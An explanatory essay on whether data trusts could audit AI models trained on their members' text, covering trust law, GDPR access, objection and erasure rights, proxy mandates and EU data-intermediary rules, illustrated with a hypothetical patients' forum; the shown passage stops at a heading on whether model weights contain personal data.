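# Data trusts and the auditing of AI models trained on their members' data

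## What is a data trust, and what would auditing a model on members' behalf involve?

A data trust is an arrangement in which independent trustees hold or exercise data rights for many people and owe those people a duty of loyalty. Data protection law gives individuals these rights over information about them, such as the right to obtain a copy of it or demand its erasure. In Europe they come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law in force since 2018, which the UK has kept in amended form. The best-known version of a data trust comes from the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), they mainly had hospitals, social media companies and credit agencies in mind.

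Companies that train large AI models, called developers here, present a similar problem on a larger scale. A developer may use text from hundreds of millions of people. Any of them can write to ask whether their text was used, but hardly any could check the reply. A data trust might check it for them if it had audit access, which is permission to examine a model, its training data or the process that produced it in order to test the developer's claims. It is unclear whether a trust could get this access by law or by bargaining, and how much an auditor could prove with it. Both depend partly on what kind of body a trust is.

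### How a legal trust works

Suppose a dying shopkeeper transfers the lease on her shop to a friend, on written terms that the friend will manage it for her ten-year-old son until he turns eighteen. In trust law, she is the settlor, the person who puts a right into the trust. The friend is the trustee and now holds the lease, so the friend deals with the landlord and collects rent from subtenants. The boy is the beneficiary. He manages nothing, but the rent must be used for his benefit, and a court can step in on his behalf if it isn't.

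The friend owes the boy ordinary care. If burglars empty the shop despite decent locks, the friend does not have to repay the loss, since a sensible person would have done no better. The friend also owes him loyalty, and acting sensibly does not excuse a breach of that duty. Suppose the lease runs out, and the landlord refuses to renew it for a child but offers it to the friend personally. The friend accepts and runs the shop at a profit. The boy has lost nothing, because he could never have had the new lease, and nobody has acted carelessly or dishonestly. The friend must still hand over the lease and the profit. England's Lord Chancellor decided a case on nearly these facts in 1726. He worried that if trustees could take such leases for themselves, they would seldom get one renewed for a child.

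Lawyers call this a fiduciary duty, and the rule about profits is as strict now as it was then. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), a group of businessmen had diverted an opportunity from firms to which they owed loyalty. They asked the court to let a fiduciary keep any profit he could have made without a breach. All seven justices refused. Lord Briggs, who gave the leading judgment, explained that the rule exists to deter breaches, because a fiduciary who knows he will have to give up the money has less reason to breach his duty. Compensation for loss is a separate matter. The person who is owed loyalty can give fully informed consent to the profit, and a court can make an allowance for the fiduciary's work and skill, so the rule is not absolute.

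Delacroix and Lawrence want this stricter duty for personal data because they think a duty of care is too weak. A duty of care requires reasonable steps against reasonably foreseeable harm, but people give away data in small pieces that are each harmless, so the harm builds up slowly and is hard to foresee from any one disclosure. Delacroix and Lawrence also point out that when beneficiaries complain, the trustees must prove that they acted in the beneficiaries' interests. This would matter a good deal in an audit, because members who cannot see inside a developer's systems also cannot see what their trustee did there, and would struggle to prove disloyalty.

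### From a "privacy tax" to pooled rights

Delacroix and Lawrence credit the law scholar Lilian Edwards with first seeing what trusts might do for personal data. In *The Problem with Privacy*, Edwards (2004) compared consumers and the companies that collect their data to the parties in a trust. She proposed a "privacy tax" on those companies' profits to pay for no-fault compensation, better enforcement and privacy tools. Delacroix and Lawrence read this scheme as making the company the trustee, which they consider a flaw because a business that makes money from the data has its own interest in it and so cannot offer undivided loyalty. They raise the same objection to later proposals to make online platforms fiduciaries for their users.

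Lawrence's own version began in conversations with a barrister, Jonathan Price, in early 2015. By the time he published it, the Royal Free Hospital in London had shared the records of up to 1.6 million patients with Google DeepMind. In *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (2016), published in the Guardian, Lawrence asked who in that arrangement acted on the patients' behalf. The hospital's clinicians had their research careers to consider, and DeepMind had commercial interests. He proposed a mutual organisation whose only goal would be to manage data for its members. He modelled it on Victorian land societies. After the Reform Act of 1832, the right to vote depended on owning freehold land, which most people could not afford, so the societies bought large tracts and divided them among their members. In a blog post of the same year, *Data trusts* (2016), he set out the roles in trust-law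 terms and imagined a trust for a single disease, with patients, relatives and sympathetic strangers as its members.

Lawrence's 2016 op-ed referred to a "duty of care", which the 2019 article rejects as insufficient. The op-ed also had people pool their data, with the trustees as controllers (the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data). In the 2019 version, members pool their rights instead, so the trustees can leave the data where it is and exercise those rights against whichever company holds it. This design is more useful for a model audit because a company already has the members' text, and a trust that could only guard a store of data would be too late to protect it.

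Delacroix and Lawrence's 2019 proposal calls for many trusts, publicly or privately funded and each with its own terms, because people differ in what they want done with their data. One trust might open its members' data to medical research, another might seek the best price, and a third might aim for the least risk. People could choose among them and move when they changed their minds. For this to work, they argue, new trusts must be easy to set up, data must be secure, and a person's data must be movable between systems and erasable from any of them. A trust's leverage depends on erasure, since trustees who cannot withdraw data have little to back up a complaint. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that the law only partly provides for this, and that people in Europe could not yet hand their rights of access, erasure and portability to a trustee without new legislation. They see no obstacle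 in principle, however, to holding such rights on trust.

Some of their case studies come close to auditing. Trustees could use their members' right to information to make credit reference agencies more open, and could monitor whether medical researchers keep to agreed safeguards. Examining how a company trained a model goes further than either but is the same kind of work.

### Other things with the same name

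Since 2017, people have used the term "data trust" for many things that are not trusts. That year, a review for the UK government recommended data trusts as a way of getting data to organisations that build AI. These were to be repeatable frameworks of terms under which one organisation shares data with another. Delacroix and Lawrence could not see what such frameworks had in common with a legal trust. In October 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a "civic data trust" for the data from a new district of Toronto. According to the Global Solutions Initiative, this proposal did a lot to spread the term. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found people using it for a mutual organisation, a legal structure and a plain store of data.

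The Open Data Institute's own usage also changed. It ran pilots in 2019, one of them on wildlife data. When it reported on them, its chief executive, Jeni Tennison, listed "people-led data trusts" among the *other* models that needed research, according to the legal news service Out-Law. A year later, the institute's *Data trusts in 2020* defined them as "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data", which is close to Delacroix and Lawrence's definition. Practice has changed more slowly. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, from the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), drew on a review of working projects. Most reported delivering four or five of the six functions of a data trust, but there was an emerging gap between theory and practice over the role of the trustees. This gap is a problem for auditing on members' behalf, which depends on trustees more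 than on anything else.

Data cooperatives resemble trusts more closely. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treats them as a separate model, and they differ from trusts most clearly in who decides. Keller, a researcher at the Open Data Institute, distinguishes bodies whose members decide individually, collectively or by delegation. MIDATA, a health data cooperative, combines the first two. Its members govern the organisation at a general assembly, but each grants or refuses access to their own records. Open Data Manchester planned for members to share every decision about access, but gave that up after finding that "people value the same data differently". A trust works by delegation. Its terms can require the trustees to consult members constantly, which makes it much like a cooperative, but the trustees still owe a duty of loyalty that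 a court can enforce. Delegation suits an audit because a developer might show its records to one or two people under strict conditions but would never show them to a general assembly.

### A patients' forum

In a hypothetical case, a data trust acts for 100,000 members of an online forum for people with long-term illnesses. Over fifteen years, they have written about symptoms, drugs, pregnancies and employers, mostly under pseudonyms. Their posts total about 2 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so each member has written an average of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words. A developer has trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. If the training data included every post, about one token in 7,500 came from the forum.

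The members want to know three things:

- whether the developer used their posts;
- whether someone could extract health details about them from the model;
- whether the developer honoured the deletion requests that some of them sent.

The last of these is vague. A developer might delete a post from its stored data but leave alone the model that has already learned from it, or it might keep the post in storage and only exclude it from future training. Members who hear that their request "has gone through" could reasonably believe either. The trust also has to prepare by collecting its members' usernames, because beneficiaries have to be identifiable, a requirement that Element AI and Nesta's *Data Trusts*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop, points out. The resulting list links real people to illnesses, so it is about as sensitive as anything on the forum.

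### From forum post to model

The training pipeline is the series of steps a developer follows to turn raw text into a model, together with the code and logs of those steps. Details differ between companies, but a post on the forum would typically go through the pipeline as follows.

1. *Collection.* An automated crawler copies the forum's public pages. The posts may also arrive by other routes: in a public archive of web pages, under a licence from the forum's owner, or as quotations on another site. A developer that blocks the forum's address can still end up with its text.
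2. *Filtering.* Software strips out menus and advertisements, then discards pages that look like spam or score badly for quality. It may also mask email addresses and phone numbers. A sentence such as "my daughter started on lithium in March" contains nothing that a simple filter of this sort would catch.
3. *Deduplication.* The developer removes repeated passages, because a model memorises text more readily the more often it sees it. Near-copies can survive.
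4. *Mixing.* Engineers decide how much of each source to use. They may repeat a valuable source several times and take only a sample of a poor one. The outcome is the training corpus, the full body of data on which the model trains.
5. *Pretraining.* The model predicts the next token, over and over, and after each batch of text the software adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, to make the prediction better. The developer saves copies of the weights along the way.
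6. *Post-training.* The developer trains the model further on sample conversations, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Forum posts can enter here too, for instance if another model has rewritten them as questions and answers.
7. *Release.* The developer puts filters around the model that block some requests and some replies.

An auditor can't look up a post in the finished model, because whatever remains of it is spread over the weights and mixed with the effects of all the other training data. Examining the earlier steps in the model's development is a better way to find out what data was used, but the auditor has to test the model to learn what it can output.

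### Levels of audit access

The trustees would presumably appoint a technical auditor, whose findings would depend on how much access the developer grants. The table lists levels of access, from the least a developer might concede to the most.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can settle for the forum's members |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | Read the developer's public description of its data | Whether the developer acknowledges using the forum, if the description goes down to single websites |
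| Queries to the model | Send prompts and study the replies, sometimes with the probability of each token | Whether health details come out under the prompts tried; some evidence of use |
| Search of the corpus | Match members' posts against the stored training text | Which posts are there, in how many copies, and whether deleted ones remain |
| Logs and code | Read the filtering rules, the mixing proportions and the dated records of each training run | Whether stored posts reached a particular run, how often, and whether a deletion came before it |
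| Weights | Run the model without the outer filters, as often as needed, and compare saved versions | How readily health details can be extracted, and whether a later version still yields them |
| Presence on site | Choose what to inspect on the developer's own systems, and question its staff | Whether the corpus, logs and weights are the ones the developer really used |

The order reflects what the developer gives up, and more access is not always better for a given question. An auditor with only the weights could attempt membership inference, a statistical test that uses the model's behaviour to infer whether given text was in the corpus, but a search of the corpus would show this directly. A search can't show whether the model would ever repeat a member's post, however. For the forum, the most useful combination is probably a corpus search and the logs to settle questions of use and deletion,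 plus extensive queries to test whether posts can be extracted from the model.

To search for deleted posts, the auditor needs a record of their text. The trust could keep a copy, which the author wanted gone, or a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that can't readily be turned back into a long post. A fingerprint of a whole post won't match if the pipeline changed even one character, so the auditor would want fingerprints of many short overlapping passages, but the text behind those is easier to guess.

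At every level of access short of being on site, the developer chooses what the auditor sees. An engineer could remove the forum from the corpus a week before the company offered a search of it, and the search would find nothing. An auditor on site who was free to compare backups, file dates and the logs of the original training run would at least have a chance of noticing the removal.

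## Can data rights be held on trust and exercised by a trustee?

Before trustees could send an auditor to a developer, they would need some legal power over their members' rights. Members could transfer the rights outright, so that the trustees could use them in their own name. Or members could keep the rights and authorise the trustees to use them, as a landlord authorises a letting agent to collect rent. Scholars of data trusts have mostly debated transfer, but authorisation is much easier to achieve.

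### Data may not be property, but a trustee can hold a right

*Data trusts*, a 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute by Queen Mary University of London and the law firms BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons, concluded that data "is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense" and so could not be held in a legal trust. The institute agreed, calling UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts and recommending more work on corporate structures, according to Out-Law, which Pinsent Masons publishes.

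The legal report gave two further reasons, and Lau, Penner and Wong (2019) answer both in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*. The first was that trustees must serve the beneficiaries and not the wider public. Lau et al. reply that a charitable trust can serve the public, and that useful research counts as a charitable purpose. The second was that trustees may not profit from a trust, which would put off companies hoping to gain from shared data. Lau et al. point out that a trust can pay its trustees, and that a trustee can also be one of several beneficiaries. Neither reason is much of a problem for an audit trust, which exists to serve its members and should not have a trustee who hopes to profit.

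The property objection is harder to dismiss, because English judges have long refused to treat information as property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database wanted to keep it until the publisher paid its bill, as a garage can keep a car. The Court of Appeal held that nobody can do this with a database, because it is not a physical thing. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 opened the category of property to some digital things, such as crypto-tokens, but did not make information property.

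Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trustee holds a right, not the data. Their example is a bank balance. When a solicitor looks after £50,000 for a house buyer, the bank owes the solicitor that sum, and the solicitor holds the claim against the bank on trust for the buyer. A trustee could likewise hold the right to demand a copy of someone's posts, whether or not anybody owns the posts.

The property lawyer Ben McFarlane makes a similar argument in the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (2019). He explains that lawyers use the word "property" to answer different questions. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), a majority of the House of Lords held that interfering with another person's contractual rights does not make someone strictly liable, whereas taking that person's car does. For that purpose, a contractual right is not property, yet people put contractual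 rights on trust every day. Cases like *Datateam* therefore do not settle what a trustee can hold, and the legal report was wrong to rule out trusts on this ground.

### Can the right reach the trustee?

Delacroix and Lawrence also rely on *Don King v Warren*, a dispute between two boxing promoters that reached the Court of Appeal in 1999. Frank Warren had contracts with boxers that he could not transfer. He had gone into partnership with Don King, and the court ruled that he held the contracts on trust for the partnership. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that even a non-transferable right may be held on trust.

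This is true, but it helps a data trust less than it seems to, because Warren remained the boxers' promoter and became the trustee himself. If the forum's members followed his example, each of them would hold her own right of access on trust for the group, and the independent trustee would hold nothing. Lau and colleagues add that when a right is tied to one person, only that person can hold title to it, so replacing her as trustee requires a second trustee to manage what she still formally holds. They also think the case was poorly reasoned, because the court could have ruled that only the earnings from the contracts were on trust.

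An independent trustee therefore needs members to be able to transfer, or assign, their rights. McFarlane thinks a trustee could hold any GDPR right that corresponds to a duty the controller owes. If members could assign those rights, which he calls a big "if", a trustee could use them collectively, much as a trustee for bondholders deals with a borrower.

According to Lau and colleagues, any right with economic value can be held on trust, but a purely personal one can't. They use bankruptcy to explain the difference. If an employee goes bankrupt, his claim for damages for wrongful dismissal is available to his creditors, but his statutory right to get his job back after an unfair dismissal is not, because it is personal to him. The rights to vote and to choose a spouse are personal too. Delacroix and Lawrence see no reason of public policy to treat data rights like the right to vote. They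 also distinguish data rights from a licence to practise dentistry, which a Canadian court considered inseparable from the dentist.

By the same test, however, the rights that matter most for an audit look rather personal. A person who asks for a copy of her data is not claiming money. The GDPR does not protect the dead, so unless a country has made its own rule, her right of access lapses when she dies instead of passing to her executors. In the preamble to a 2022 law on data sharing, EU legislators also described GDPR rights as personal rights that people cannot waive. A court would probably refuse to recognise an outright transfer of a right of access or erasure. It would be more likely to recognise the transfer of a claim for compensation, because that is a claim for money.

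This is a serious limitation for a forum of people with long-term illnesses, because some of those who posted over the past fifteen years will have died, and in most cases the trustees could not demand or delete anything on their behalf.

### American objections

In *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts*, Marinotti argues that American trust law does not allow general data trusts. People use the word "data" for personal information, digital files, trade secrets and much else, and he thinks lawyers must first establish which of these can be trust property. He adds that if data trusts need legislation, legislators should compare them with other schemes that would also need it.

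The first part of his argument depends heavily on American law. The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, so an American trust often has only data to hold, whereas a European one can start from existing rights. Participants at a 2021 workshop of the Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme, found that a data trust requires individual rights that someone can hold on trust, and that these rights differ between countries. The point is disputed even in the United States. Porcaro (*In trust, data*, 2021) thinks that data can generally be trust property under current law, either as a particular database on a particular server or as a right to query one.

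Marinotti's demand for a comparison also applies in Europe. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that their full scheme needs legislation, so legislators could fairly ask why they should pass a law on data trusts rather than, for example, give regulators more auditors.

Porcaro has two objections of his own, neither of which depends on American law. He thinks the name "data trust" will lead people to expect a duty of loyalty from bodies that owe none. He also argues that a trust cannot confine the effects of its decisions to its members. If patients with a chronic condition pool their records and someone trains a predictive model on those records, the model can affect the care, job prospects or insurance of everyone with the condition, including people who refused to join. A cautious trust also cannot protect its members from what other patients reveal.

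This is a strong objection to the idea that a trust could protect its members from inferences about their health. Even if a developer removed every post from the forum, its model could still learn from other websites that people on lithium need regular blood tests. It is a weaker objection to auditing, because the members are asking what happened to their own posts, which a trustee can investigate without controlling anyone else's data.

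Porcaro also proposes an unusual use of trust law, in which whoever receives a dataset becomes its trustee and whoever supplies it is the beneficiary. If the recipient trained a model on the data without permission, the supplier could claim the model or have it retrained without having to prove harm. The Structural Genomics Consortium, a research organisation, already supplies laboratory reagents on trust so that recipients cannot patent what they do with them. Since trustees normally have to account to beneficiaries for what they hold, a developer that accepted data on these terms would also have to explain to the supplier how it had used the data. But these duties arise only if the developer agrees to the trust, so they would not bind one that had simply copied the forum's public pages.

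### Who can act for a data subject?

If members can't transfer their rights, they may still be able to authorise someone else to use them. Article 80(1) GDPR is the obvious place to look for a rule on this. It entitles a data subject (the person whom personal data is about) to mandate a suitable body to do several things on her behalf:

- complain to a data protection regulator (Article 77);
- take that regulator to court (Article 78);
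- take a controller, or a company processing data for it, to court (Article 79);
- receive compensation (Article 82), where national law provides for it.

The body must be a non-profit, have statutory objectives in the public interest and be active in protecting people's data rights. Lawyers have argued over whether the proviso about national law covers the whole list or only compensation. Delacroix and Lawrence cite an analysis by the legal scholar Alexia Pato, who concludes that the proviso covers only compensation.

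Access, erasure and portability are not on the list, so Delacroix and Lawrence thought trustees would need new legislation to exercise these rights. They believed a member state could pass such a law without breaching EU law, because it would not add to controllers' obligations. They also noted that a company or contractual scheme would face the same obstacle, so it was no reason to prefer either to a trust.

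Article 80(1) of the GDPR guarantees that people everywhere in the EU can use a certain kind of body for certain purposes. It does not forbid them to use an agent for other purposes, and reading the omission of those purposes as a ban probably goes too far. People can do most things through an agent without a statute that lists each one. British solicitors were already sending access requests for their clients in 2019.

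The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in its guidelines on the right of access, finalised in 2023, that a third party can make an access request on someone's behalf. The Board noted that the GDPR does not regulate the authorisation itself, so controllers have to check national law on matters such as powers of attorney. Controllers should be able to show that the authorisation existed, because sending personal data to the wrong person can be a data breach. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who wrote them also handle complaints about refused requests.

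Similarly, the UK regulator's guidance allows a relative, friend or solicitor to make an access request on someone's behalf, but they must provide evidence of authority, such as a signed letter. Some non-profits have used such mandates on a larger scale, including Worker Info Exchange, which acts for drivers and couriers.

A trustee can therefore make access requests today, but the process is inconvenient. Each of the forum's 100,000 members would have to sign a mandate and, since most wrote under pseudonyms, prove which username was theirs. The developer could query any mandate or proof, and might send its reply to the member instead of the trustee. The Board's guidelines do not oblige a controller to upload data to a third party's online portal if it has another secure and efficient way to answer, and the UK guidance also lets a controller reply directly to the individual when it has doubts.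 If only one member in ten passed the reply on, the trustee would have 10,000 replies instead of 100,000.

There is less legal authority on erasure requests made by proxy, but the same reasoning should apply. A controller might reasonably ask for clearer proof that the member authorised the request, though, because a mistaken deletion can be hard to undo. A vague mandate to "manage my data" would give the developer an excuse to refuse.

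Article 80(1) still matters for complaints and court action, but its conditions do not fit trust law well. An ordinary private trust exists to benefit particular people, while a body under Article 80(1) must have objectives in the public interest. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 also requires such a body to devote its income to charitable or public purposes and forbids it to distribute its assets among its members. One of the trusts Delacroix and Lawrence imagine would seek the best price for members' data and presumably pay it out to them, so it would almost certainly not qualify. A charitable trust would qualify more easily, but it has no individual beneficiaries who can sue a disloyal trustee. In England the Attorney General or the Charity Commission enforces it for them, so the forum's members would give up much of what makes a trust attractive.

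### Authorised agents and consent managers

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act and its regulations, a person can appoint an "authorised agent", either an individual or a business, to ask a company what data it holds about her, or to have that data corrected or deleted. The company may ask the agent for her signed permission. It may also ask her to verify her identity or confirm the permission directly, unless she has given the agent a formal power of attorney. The agent must keep her information secure and may use it only to carry out her requests, verify them or prevent fraud. These rules make clear that companies have to deal with agents, but they do not make the agent a trustee.

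India comes closer to a fiduciary model. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 created "consent managers", companies that register with a regulator and run a platform through which people give, review and withdraw consent. The rules, published in November 2025, require a consent manager to act in a fiduciary capacity towards the people who use it and to avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that process their data. It must also have a net worth of at least 20 million rupees and be unable to read the personal data that passes through its platform. The rules scheduled registration to start in November 2026.

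This last requirement is sensible for a company that relays consent between banks and their customers, but it would make a consent manager a poor auditor. An auditor searching a training corpus for the forum's posts needs their text, or at least fingerprints of it. A consent manager also deals with consent, and the forum's members never gave any that they could now withdraw.

A bigger problem for the forum is that both laws exclude much public information. California's definition of personal information leaves out what a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. India's Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. A developer would argue that these exclusions cover posts on an open forum, and might well be right. The GDPR has no such general exclusion. So California and India have clearer rules about who may act for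 people, but Europe gives forum members more rights for a representative to exercise.

Indian law improves on the GDPR in one respect, by letting a person nominate someone to exercise her rights if she dies or becomes incapacitated. This provision would be worth copying for a patients' forum.

### Europe's rules for data intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates bodies somewhat like data trusts. It covers "data intermediation services", which connect people or organisations that have data with others that want to use it. These include data cooperatives and services that help people exercise their GDPR rights. A provider must notify a national authority before it starts and run the service through a separate legal entity. It may not use the data for its own purposes.

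A provider that helps people exercise their rights must also act in their best interests, in particular by explaining the proposed uses of their data before they consent. The preamble calls this a fiduciary duty, but it is weaker than the duty in trust law in at least one way. The Act provides for supervision by a national authority but does not itself let members make a disloyal trustee hand over its profits, as trust law does. They would have to find that remedy in national law.

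In its 2020 proposal, the European Commission stated that individuals could not confer or delegate their GDPR rights to a data cooperative. The final text replaced this with the milder statement that these are personal rights which people cannot waive. A member who lets a trustee send an access request for her has not waived her rights, provided that she can still send one herself and can dismiss the trustee. A permanent transfer of those rights would be much harder to reconcile with the final text.

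The Act would not cover every data trust. If the forum's trustees negotiated a licence for developers to train on members' posts, they would probably be running an intermediation service. If they only investigated what a developer had already done, the Act would probably not apply, because they would not be arranging any data sharing.

The Data Governance Act may not last much longer in its present form. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as meant to cut companies' compliance costs. The proposal would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act, a 2023 law best known for its rules on data from connected devices. Registration would become voluntary, and a provider would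 no longer need a separate legal entity for the service. A trust would be cheaper to set up, but the duties attached to registration would bind only providers that chose to register. Members of an unregistered trust would need to secure the trustee's loyalty through the deed.

The package is not yet law. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Commission had proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. Developers could have used this to argue that posts written under a pseudonym such as "bluekettle72" were not personal data in their hands, which would have left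 the author with no rights for a trustee to exercise.

The European Parliament has been slower. noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments from MEPs on the GDPR and electronic privacy. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December 2026 that the Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within the EPP, its largest group. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission still have to agree on a text, and until they do the Data Governance Act remains in force.

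### What the forum's trustees could sign today

A trust deed alone would not give the forum's trustees the power to make access requests, but mandates would. In English law, mandates would normally also place the trustees under a duty of loyalty, because agents are normally fiduciaries. But a mandate is a poor way to hold anything that belongs to the group, so the trustees would do best to have a trust deed for that purpose and mandates for the access requests.

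| What the trustees need | How they get it | What happens when a member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Power to request access or erasure | A mandate from each member | The power ends for that member |
| Power to complain or go to court for members | A mandate to a non-profit that meets the conditions of Article 80(1) | The power ends for that member |
| A developer's promise to allow an audit | A contract in the trustee's name, held under the deed | The promise stands for everyone else |
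| Copyright in members' longer posts | A signed, written assignment to the trustee | The trustee keeps it, unless the deed provides for its return |
| Money for auditors and lawyers | Fees or donations, held under the deed | The fund continues |

A trust deed adds most in the third row. Nobody in the property debate would dispute that a trustee can hold a contractual right against a developer. The trustee could enforce the right without 100,000 signatures, a court could replace a trustee who neglected it, and the trustee's own creditors could not claim it. However, the developer must first agree to the contract.

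Copyright, in the fourth row, avoids the difficulty over assignment because it is transferable property. But it protects the wording of a post, not the facts about someone's health, and some posts are too short or ordinary to qualify.

The trustee should probably be a non-profit company, so that its directors can change without every member having to sign a new mandate. Its objects would have to satisfy Article 80(1) of the GDPR, so any payments to members should go through a separate body. Ireland would be a reasonable place to set it up because it is one of the few EU countries with an established law of trusts. Members in Germany or France could sign mandates that follow their own national law.

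The mandates would have to be revocable. The deed also could not stop a member from sending her own request to the developer, because people cannot waive their GDPR rights. Under English law, an ordinary mandate ends if the member dies or loses mental capacity. A member who expects to lose capacity could make a lasting power of attorney, which would remain valid after she lost it, but each member would have to make and register her own. Without one, the trustees could not act for some of the forum's most seriously ill members once those members could no longer act for themselves.

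## How far into a model do data subjects' own rights reach?

A mandate lets a trustee use a member's rights but does not add to them, so the forum's trustees can get no further into a developer's systems than a member could on her own. If a trustee used every right held by the member who posts as "bluekettle72", the developer might have to tell her which of her posts it had stored and where it got them, and might have to stop using them. It would not have to let her, or an auditor acting for her, check whether its answer was true.

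### What an access request can obtain

Article 15 GDPR entitles her to:

- a copy of her personal data;
- information about its source and use;
- an explanation of the logic behind some automated decisions about her.

The developer has one month to answer, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous.

In a 2023 case about the Austrian credit agency CRIF, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. A controller has to hand over whole documents or database extracts only if the person needs them to exercise her rights. Most forum posts make sense on their own, so bluekettle72 would get her posts as the developer stored them, but not the surrounding file, which also contains other people's posts. She might also get any label that the filtering software attached to a post, such as a quality score. In 2017 the court treated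 an examiner's comments on an exam script as the candidate's personal data, and a score is similar. She has a much weaker claim to the filtering rule that produced the score, because the rule affects her post but isn't information about her. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, the court similarly held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself the applicant's personal data.

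The information about source and use may be more useful to her than the copy, since she already knows what she wrote. The developer must state its purposes, how long it will keep the data, who has received it and whatever it knows about where the data came from. The information about source should reveal whether the developer crawled the forum, used a public archive or bought a licence from the forum's owner. A Finnish case from 2023 may also entitle her to dates. A bank employee who was also a customer wanted to know who had looked at his account. The court held that he could learn when and why employees had consulted his data, though not normally their names. By analogy, bluekettle72 could ask when the developer used her posts in a training run. The developer would object that passing trillions of tokens through a model is nothing like an employee opening one account, and a court might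 well agree.

The right to an explanation covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind her rating. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but the company might show her how different data would have changed the result. So even where this right applies, it does not give people access to the code. It does not apply to most of the forum's members, because training a language model is not a decision about any of them.

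The ruling's treatment of trade secrets is more useful to a trust. Austrian law generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A developer therefore could not refuse access merely by claiming trade secrecy. But the information would go to a judge or official, and the trust's auditor would see it only with their permission.

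Under Article 15, a member gets only information that the developer compiles about itself. If it says it holds forty of her posts, she can't tell whether it holds two hundred, or whether it searched the right version of the corpus. She has no right to watch the search, repeat it or question the engineer who ran it. Pooling the members' rights does not change this, because 100,000 access requests produce 100,000 sets of personal data. On the figures used earlier, those sets would add up to at most one token in 7,500 of the training corpus.

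### Text that the developer scraped

A company that gets personal data from someone other than the person it concerns must normally tell that person within a month. Developers do not write to the millions of people whose posts they scrape. They can rely on Article 14(5)(b), which exempts a controller if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This is a reasonable excuse for a web crawl, since the developer has no addresses for most authors and collecting them would intrude further on their privacy. A developer that relies on the exemption must protect people's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have sent them. A privacy notice that refers only to "publicly available sources" is a poor substitute, because members cannot tell from it whether the forum they post on is one of those sources.

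The excuse of disproportionate effort does not extend to people who ask for their data. Article 15 has no such exception, and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access confirm that there is no general one. A developer can't refuse bluekettle72's request simply because searching 15 trillion tokens is laborious.

The developer has a better defence in Article 11 of the GDPR. A controller that does not need to know who people are need not collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, her rights of access, erasure and portability do not apply until she supplies details that identify her. Training does not require authors' names, and a pipeline may strip out usernames early on, so a developer that receives only her legal name could truthfully reply that it can't find her.

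A trust would help a lot with this, because it could send the developer her username, the addresses of the pages and some passages from her posts, so that the developer only had to match text. It would also have to show that the posts are hers, because anyone can copy a public post. The trustees might ask her to send them a code from her forum account and then certify the result to the developer. If the forum had closed, they would need old confirmation emails or help from its former owner.

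However, if she proves her identity, a developer that had only a nickname would learn who bluekettle72 is and what illness she has. Her mandate should therefore require the trustees to withhold her legal name unless the developer shows that it needs the name.

### Objection and erasure

The right to data portability in Article 20 covers data that a person provided to the controller under a contract or with her consent, which excludes scraped posts. If she had typed the same words into the developer's chatbot, she would probably have a right to receive them.

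The right to object is more promising. Developers usually justify scraping as a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires no consent. It applies if the processing is necessary for a lawful aim and the data subject's interests do not override that aim. Article 21 lets a data subject object for reasons related to her particular situation. The developer must then stop processing her data unless it demonstrates compelling reasons that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

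The developer has to prove its case, which helps the trustees, but each objection needs individual grounds, and these are awkward to gather on a large scale. If the trustees paste one paragraph into 100,000 objections, the developer learns nothing about anyone's situation. The trustees would do better to ask members about their circumstances in a short questionnaire, for example whether an employer could recognise them from what they wrote.

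Erasure under Article 17 also needs a ground, such as a successful objection or unlawful processing. There are exceptions, for example where research would become impossible without the data. If the trustees succeed, the developer must delete the posts from its stored corpus, which also keeps them out of later training runs unless the developer collects them again. It is much less clear what the developer must do about a model already trained on them.

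### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

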